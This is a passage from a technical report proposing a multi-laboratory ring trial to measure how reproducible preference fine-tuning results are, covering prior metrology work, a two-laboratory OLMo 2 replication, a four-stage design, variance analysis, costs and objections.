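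Companies also tune their systems to the test. AMD's v6.0 fine-tuning entry starts with a 4-bit number format and switches to an 8-bit one partway through. This is legitimate engineering, because the benchmark measures how quickly a system reaches the target loss. But if the target were a 60% win rate, the quickest way to reach it might be to exploit the judge model's bias toward long answers.

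## A ring trial for preference fine-tuning: design, cost and objections

MLPerf compares companies by how fast they train a model. A ring trial for preference fine-tuning would compare the trained models, and could show how much of any disagreement between laboratories comes from testing, code or annotators. Since at least 2019, researchers have urged the AI field to borrow from metrology, the science of measurement, but mostly to improve testing.

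### Earlier proposals

Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019), in *Metrology for AI*, treated benchmarks as measuring instruments. Researchers often rank two AI systems without checking whether the benchmark can detect the difference between them, which is like using a metre stick to find out which of two sheets of paper is thicker. The paper's example was a set of 353 word pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 10, where a person's rating may depend on which pair came just before. Welty and colleagues also held that changing the raters' guidelines creates a new instrument. By that standard, two laboratories with different annotation guides have different instruments, even if both call the result "helpfulness".

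In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) compared language model tests to early microscopes, which scientists built for their own use. They wanted a separate profession of "model metrology" to build tests for particular uses, with definite rules and freshly generated questions. For example, an airline could test whether its chatbot ever promises a discount that company policy rules out. They were wary of human preferences, which they considered expensive to gather and hard to replicate. The warning is fair, but a trial of preference fine-tuning has to use human preferences.

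*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) outlines a formal theory that would define what each AI measurement means and which comparisons it allows. Perrier expects such a theory to help laboratories replicate each other's work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists metrology among its research areas and describes current approaches to measuring AI risk as generally lacking standardisation, repeatability and precision.

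National metrology institutes, which maintain their countries' measurement standards, have started programmes too. The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) plans to work on standard datasets and on testing throughout an AI system's development and use, as set out in *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*. Hoffmann's *Getting the Measure of AI* (March 2026) introduces an NPL report that calls for continuous evaluation and measures of real-world impact. Some of NPL's research instead uses machine learning as a measuring device. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024) describe a program that detects when a piece of metal melts inside a temperature sensor, so that the sensor can recalibrate itself.

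China's market regulator and its economic planning agency released a guideline on AI metrology in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese authorities unveil roadmap for AI metrology capacity building* (2026). It calls for reference and test datasets (Tang, *Advancing AI Metrology Capabilities*, 2026) and aims to supply good data for training and evaluation.

The British and Chinese programmes therefore cover part of training, mainly the quality of the data. Standard data would remove one source of disagreement but would not show how much laboratories differ when they train on it. No one seems to have published a trial in which several laboratories carry out the same preference fine-tuning, although companies may have run one privately.

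Some teams do check their training against another team's models. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), which presents a set of open models for comparing pretraining methods and datasets, tests them against 1.7-billion-parameter models from Hugging Face. The open-sci-ref models did at least as well, although Hugging Face trained its models on 50 billion more tokens. This shows that the open-sci-ref training procedure is sound, but not how closely two laboratories would agree if both followed it.

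### One recipe in two laboratories

Chang and colleagues came closer to a two-laboratory trial when they checked their set-up before their main experiments. They repeated the supervised fine-tuning and DPO of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on their own hardware, using the Allen Institute's public code, data and commands. Then they compared their model's refusals with those of the institute's released model.

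They had registered two criteria in advance. Their model's refusal rate on each of seven test sets had to be within 3 points of the released model's. The correlation between the two models' refusals on individual harmful prompts also had to be no more than 0.05 below the correlation between two of their own runs with different seeds.

| Starting checkpoint | Test sets within 3 points | Correlation with released model | Correlation between their own two seeds |
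|---|---|---|---|
| The one named on the model card | 7 of 7 | 0.811 | 0.933 |
| The one that fits the released weights | 6 of 7 | 0.949 | 0.922 |

The first attempt failed on the correlation. Chang and colleagues then compared weights and found that the institute had fine-tuned a different checkpoint from the one listed on the model card. If the comparison had used only average refusal rates, the run from the wrong checkpoint would have passed and the run from the right one would have failed.

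The second attempt missed on only one test set, where the gap was 5.2 points and their own two seeds differed by 5.6. In a follow-up, they ran DPO from the institute's supervised model with the institute's seed, and every refusal rate came within 1 point of the released model's. Changing only the DPO seed moved the rates by 2.8 to 7.6 points, depending on the test set.

Moving to another laboratory's hardware seems to have mattered very little when the code, data, starting checkpoint and seed stayed the same. But the comparison covered only one outside group and one small model, so nobody can estimate a between-laboratory standard deviation from it. It also doesn't show what happens when a laboratory has to write the code or recruit the annotators.

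### Four stages

The design below is original to this report, and nobody has tried it. The organisers share less with the laboratories at each stage, so the laboratories can differ in more ways.

| Stage | What the organisers send | What each laboratory adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing | Finished checkpoints, prompts and a written test method | Testing software and hardware |
| 2. Shared materials | A starting checkpoint, preference data, a reward model and training code | Its own training runs |
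| 3. Written recipe | Only a recipe, which names the public files to use | Its own training code and reward model |
| 4. Own annotators | Pairs of answers and annotation instructions | New preference judgements |

In Stage 1, each laboratory tests the same few checkpoints several times without training any models, much as three government institutes tested one Llama model in 2024. One checkpoint should have a known fault, just as chemists sometimes add a measured amount of a substance to a sample. For example, the organisers could train a model to refuse questions about medicine doses and see which laboratories' tests detect the fault.

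In Stage 2, each laboratory runs the shared code on its own computers with three seeds. In Stage 3, each laboratory writes its own code. The recipe still specifies the exact file versions of the starting checkpoint and preference data, so everyone trains on the same judgements. If the recipe uses PPO, each laboratory also trains its own reward model, which DPO would not need.

In Stage 4, each laboratory recruits annotators to judge the same pairs of answers, then trains with its unchanged Stage 3 code. Each laboratory should divide its annotators at random into three groups, have every group judge all the pairs, and train one model on each group's judgements. The spread among its three models then includes the effect of chance differences between annotators. If the laboratory trained all three models on one set of judgements, chance differences in who it recruited would affect all of them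 and look like a laboratory effect.

The organisers should run Stage 3 before Stage 2, because laboratories that have seen the shared code will know details that the recipe left out. For the same reason, the trial needs a new recipe whose code nobody has published. The organisers could start from one of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints that *Olmo 3* provides for each stage of training, but they couldn't use Olmo's own recipe, because its training code is already public.

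Each laboratory should test its own models and also send them to the organisers, who test every model with the same set-up. Any difference between a model's two scores then comes only from testing.

### How the stages locate the cause

Each stage has its own between-laboratory variance, which the organisers estimate as in any ring trial. If the sources of disagreement are independent and simply add up, the variance in Stage 4 is

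$$\sigma_{L,4}^2 = V_{\text{testing}} + V_{\text{running}} + V_{\text{recipe}} + V_{\text{annotators}}$$

Stage 1 contains only the first term, Stage 2 the first two and Stage 3 the first three. Subtracting one stage's variance from the next therefore isolates what the new freedom added. Here is an invented result for win rates, in percentage points:

| Stage | Between-laboratory standard deviation | Variance | Growth | Share of final variance |
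|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6% |
| 2. Shared materials | 1.2 | 1.44 | 0.44 | 3% |
| 3. Written recipe | 2.5 | 6.25 | 4.81 | 30% |
| 4. Own annotators | 4.0 | 16.00 | 9.75 | 61% |

A reader of this table would conclude that shared code gives similar results in different laboratories, that the recipe needs more detail, and that the choice of annotators affects the results most. Whether the differences due to annotators count as error would depend on the purpose the annotators were meant to serve.

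Existing evidence suggests that Stage 2 would add little. Chang and colleagues also retrained twelve models after changing how the software divided supervised fine-tuning among processors. No refusal rate changed by more than 2.3 points.

Stage 3 could add a lot of variation between laboratories if the recipe leaves the learning rate open. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models with many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. For the 4-billion-parameter model, they estimate that the best combination would beat the worst in 84.5% of comparisons, while the gain from DPO itself corresponds to a win rate of 73.3%. The worst combinations left the model worse than before DPO. The best learning rate was 0.0000004 on chat tests and five times as high on tests of reasoning, knowledge and similar skills. Two laboratories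 told to "choose the best learning rate" could therefore train quite different models.

### What 54 runs can detect

Six laboratories with three seeds in each of the three training stages make 54 runs. Six is a small number for estimating a standard deviation. If seed noise is small, the relative standard error of the estimate for $p$ laboratories is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(p-1)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.32$$

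so each between-laboratory standard deviation is uncertain by about 30%. The 95% interval is wider than this might suggest. For the 4.0 in Stage 4, it runs from about 2.5 to 9.8 points.

Subtracting one estimate from the other makes the problem worse. The growth of 9.75 from Stage 3 to Stage 4 would have a standard error of about 11 if the two estimates were independent, so it could easily be due to chance. In an ordinary test of two variances, the standard deviation would have to grow by a factor of about 2.2 to be significant at the 5% level, but in the example it grows by a factor of 1.6.

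There is a better way to use the same runs. Because the same laboratories take part in every stage, the organisers can follow each laboratory's average from one stage to the next. Suppose laboratory A's average win rate rises by 5 points when it switches to its own annotators, while laboratory B's falls by 4. Neither laboratory has changed its code or its tests, so those effects cancel and the switch has moved the two laboratories 9 points relative to each other. The variance of these changes across laboratories is

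$$V_{\text{annotators}} + \frac{2\sigma_r^2}{3}$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the repeatability standard deviation and each average comes from three runs. If $\sigma_r$ is 1 point in both stages, seeds alone would give a variance of 0.67. The example's annotator effect raises it to 10.4, nearly 16 times as much, when a ratio of about 2.6 would be significant. With this analysis, six laboratories would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an annotator effect with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

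If seed noise is that small, the organisers should use fewer seeds and more laboratories. Nine laboratories with two seeds each would still take 54 runs but would reduce the uncertainty from 32% to 25%.

Even the better analysis fails when the sources of disagreement interact. If the annotators' effect depends on the code, no single number describes the effect of either. Suppose a laboratory's Stage 3 code doesn't train the model to end its answers. If that laboratory then recruits annotators who strongly dislike long answers, their judgements may partly make up for the fault, and the variance could shrink from Stage 3 to Stage 4 even though the annotators differ. To check for this, the organisers could train on the Stage 4 judgements with the shared Stage 2 code, which would take another 18 runs.

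Laboratories can also reduce the variance by aiming at a known answer. A team that knows the organisers got a win rate of 62% may keep looking for bugs until it gets 62% too, and then stop. The organisers should therefore keep their results secret until the deadline. If the estimated increase in variance between two stages is still negative, they should publish the negative number. Replacing it with zero would hide a sign that the estimate is imprecise or that the effects aren't additive.

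### The price at 7 billion parameters

The price depends mostly on the training method. *Olmo 3* puts an hour on an H100 processor at \$2, and *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* puts it at about \$3. The table uses both prices. It also assumes that a preference judgement takes two minutes and that annotators cost \$15 an hour.

| Item | Amount | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 54 DPO runs with LoRA on a small dataset, at 6 processor-hours each | 324 processor-hours | \$650–970 |
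| 54 full DPO runs on a large dataset, at 80 processor-hours each | 4,320 processor-hours | \$8,600–13,000 |
| 54 reinforcement learning runs, at 12 times the cost of full DPO | 52,000 processor-hours | \$104,000–156,000 |
| Stage 4 judgements, with 5,000 pairs for each of 18 annotator groups | 90,000 judgements | \$45,000 |
| Human ratings of 100 answers from each trained model, by three people | 16,200 ratings | \$8,100 |

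The 80 processor-hours come from the DPO stage of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The factor of 12 is a guess based on Li's smaller models, for which reinforcement learning took about six times as long as supervised fine-tuning and needed two processors instead of one. PPO at 7 billion parameters could need considerably more or less processor time. Software settings also affect the cost of training, and the change that Chang and colleagues made to supervised fine-tuning cut it by more than half for each model.

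With DPO, labour would cost more than computing, which also limits the size of the dataset. The preference data for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model contains 378,301 pairs, so having 18 groups judge all of them would take 6.8 million judgements. All three training stages should use the same 5,000 or so pairs, because otherwise a change in the amount of data would look like an effect of the annotators. Training on so few pairs should cost much less than the Tülu 3 run.

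The table leaves out staff costs. A laboratory's nine full DPO runs would cost about \$2,200 at the higher price, which is less than it would pay an engineer for a month's work turning the recipe into code.

### What to register and what to report

Before the first run, the organisers should publish:

- the measurand, including the exact prompts or how they will be drawn, the comparison answers, the judge model's file version and the sampling settings;
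- the number of runs, and the rule for picking the final checkpoint of each;
- what a laboratory must do when a run crashes or collapses;
- the difference between laboratories that users could tolerate, and the reason for choosing it;
- the analysis, including how it will treat outliers.

The tolerance is easy to get wrong. Chang and colleagues registered a limit of 3 points and a rule that they would stop if their second check exceeded it. The check exceeded it on the test set where their own seeds differed by 5.6 points, but they continued and disclosed that they had. Their follow-up allowed the greater of 3 points and the largest gap among three DPO seeds, which raised the limit to 7.6 points on one test set. That avoids false alarms, but it makes noisier tests easier to pass. The organisers could instead run the recipe about 20 times, as MLPerf does for its reference convergence points,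 and use the measured spread to decide whether the test is precise enough for the tolerance users need.

Afterwards, the organisers should report every run, including the failures, along with each laboratory's average and spread at every stage. They should give an interval for each between-laboratory standard deviation and release the answers to individual prompts, since matching averages hid the wrong starting checkpoint in the OLMo 2 check. Laboratories that find a bug after the deadline can submit a corrected result, but the original should stay in the main analysis.

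### Objections and replies

Companies rarely share their preference data, reward models or code, and they don't need to for this trial. The organisers supply open materials, and the companies return only scores and trained copies of an open model. The organisers could publish the results under code numbers instead of company names. NPL argues that national metrology institutes can work with competing companies because they are independent, which would suit them to organising the trial. It also warns that the institutes have less money and fewer staff than large technology companies, so they would probably be better organisers than participants.

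A company that reproduces an open recipe well may still have a private recipe that nobody else could follow. The company could test this itself by giving the written private recipe to a second team that has never seen the code.

Cost is a weaker objection, at least for DPO. Mahadik and colleagues used about 11,849 processor-hours for their study of DPO settings, almost three times what 54 full DPO runs would need. A group with less money could begin with Stage 1, which requires no training. The cost of PPO is harder to justify, and the organisers should probably try it only after a DPO trial has worked.

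A more serious objection is that results at 7 billion parameters may not hold for the largest models. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best learning rate generally fell as models grew beyond 1.7 billion parameters, and that the ranking of settings could change sharply even between neighbouring model sizes. Li's ranking of methods almost reversed between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. A standard deviation of 4 points in this trial would therefore be a poor predictor of the standard deviation for a frontier model.

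The causes of disagreement between laboratories may carry over to larger models better than the measured differences do. If a recipe doesn't specify how to average the loss, it is ambiguous at any size, although the consequences may be worse for a large model. Repeating Stage 2 on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model would give some idea of how well the results carry over. The Olmo team's whole sweep of DPO learning rates took 18 hours, with 64 processors per job, so one run should need at most 1,152 processor-hours. Eighteen runs would then cost no more than about \$41,000 at \$2 an hour. A smaller model would save money, but judges may not agree on how to rank its results. When Mahadik and colleagues had two judge models rank nine DPO settings, the rank correlations between the judges were 0.90 to 0.98 for models of 1.7 billion parameters and above, but −0.27 for the 0.6-billion-parameter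 model.

Laboratories might train on the test prompts, deliberately or by accident. Accidents are common because public test prompts end up in public training data. Chang and colleagues had to drop 240 of 6,532 prompts for this reason. The usual remedy is to keep test items private, as *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends. The organisers could draw one public and one private set from the same pool. All the laboratories would use the same two sets, so any difference in difficulty should be about the same for everyone. A laboratory whose models did unusually well on the public set relative to the private one would need to explain why.

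Private prompts also do not stay private, because every laboratory that tests its own models has to see them. The organisers would need new prompts for each round and would have to keep some old ones so that results could be compared between rounds.

The trial's materials will also become outdated, as checkpoints stop resembling current models and companies withdraw judge models. The organisers could archive the weights of an open judge, though it may become too weak to assess newer models. When the organisers replace a judge, the old and new judges should score the same answers. Suppose the old judge gives a win rate of 62% and the new one 67%. Subtracting 5 points from later results would be safe only if the gap were about the same for every model. If it isn't, the organisers should start a new series of results, as Welty and colleagues would count new guidelines as a new instrument.

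Laboratories can also agree closely on a wrong result, for example when they share a judge that favours long answers. Subtracting variances between stages will not reveal this bias, because a bias shared by every laboratory adds nothing to the variance. The checkpoint with a planted fault helps, since the organisers know what the tests should find, and so do the human ratings of trained models. If people prefer a model in 50% of comparisons and the judge prefers it in 65%, the organisers should publish both numbers, even if the laboratories agree closely on the judge's figure.

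Finally, laboratories may not want their models to behave the same way. One company may want a chatbot that discusses political violence in fiction, while another wants one that refuses. Both companies can still take part, because following a recipe in a trial doesn't commit anyone to releasing the model. The trial tests whether laboratories that aim for the same behaviour achieve it.

Stage 4 is harder if the instructions ask annotators for their own preferences, because those may differ between countries. Each laboratory could then recruit half its annotators from a country common to all laboratories and half from its own, and train separate models on the two halves. Disagreement between laboratories on the common-country half would mostly reflect how they recruit and instruct people. Any extra disagreement on the home-country half could be a real difference in what people want, and the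 organisers should report it by country without counting it against the recipe. This would double the Stage 4 runs from 18 to 36 and require twice as many judgements to keep the datasets the same size.
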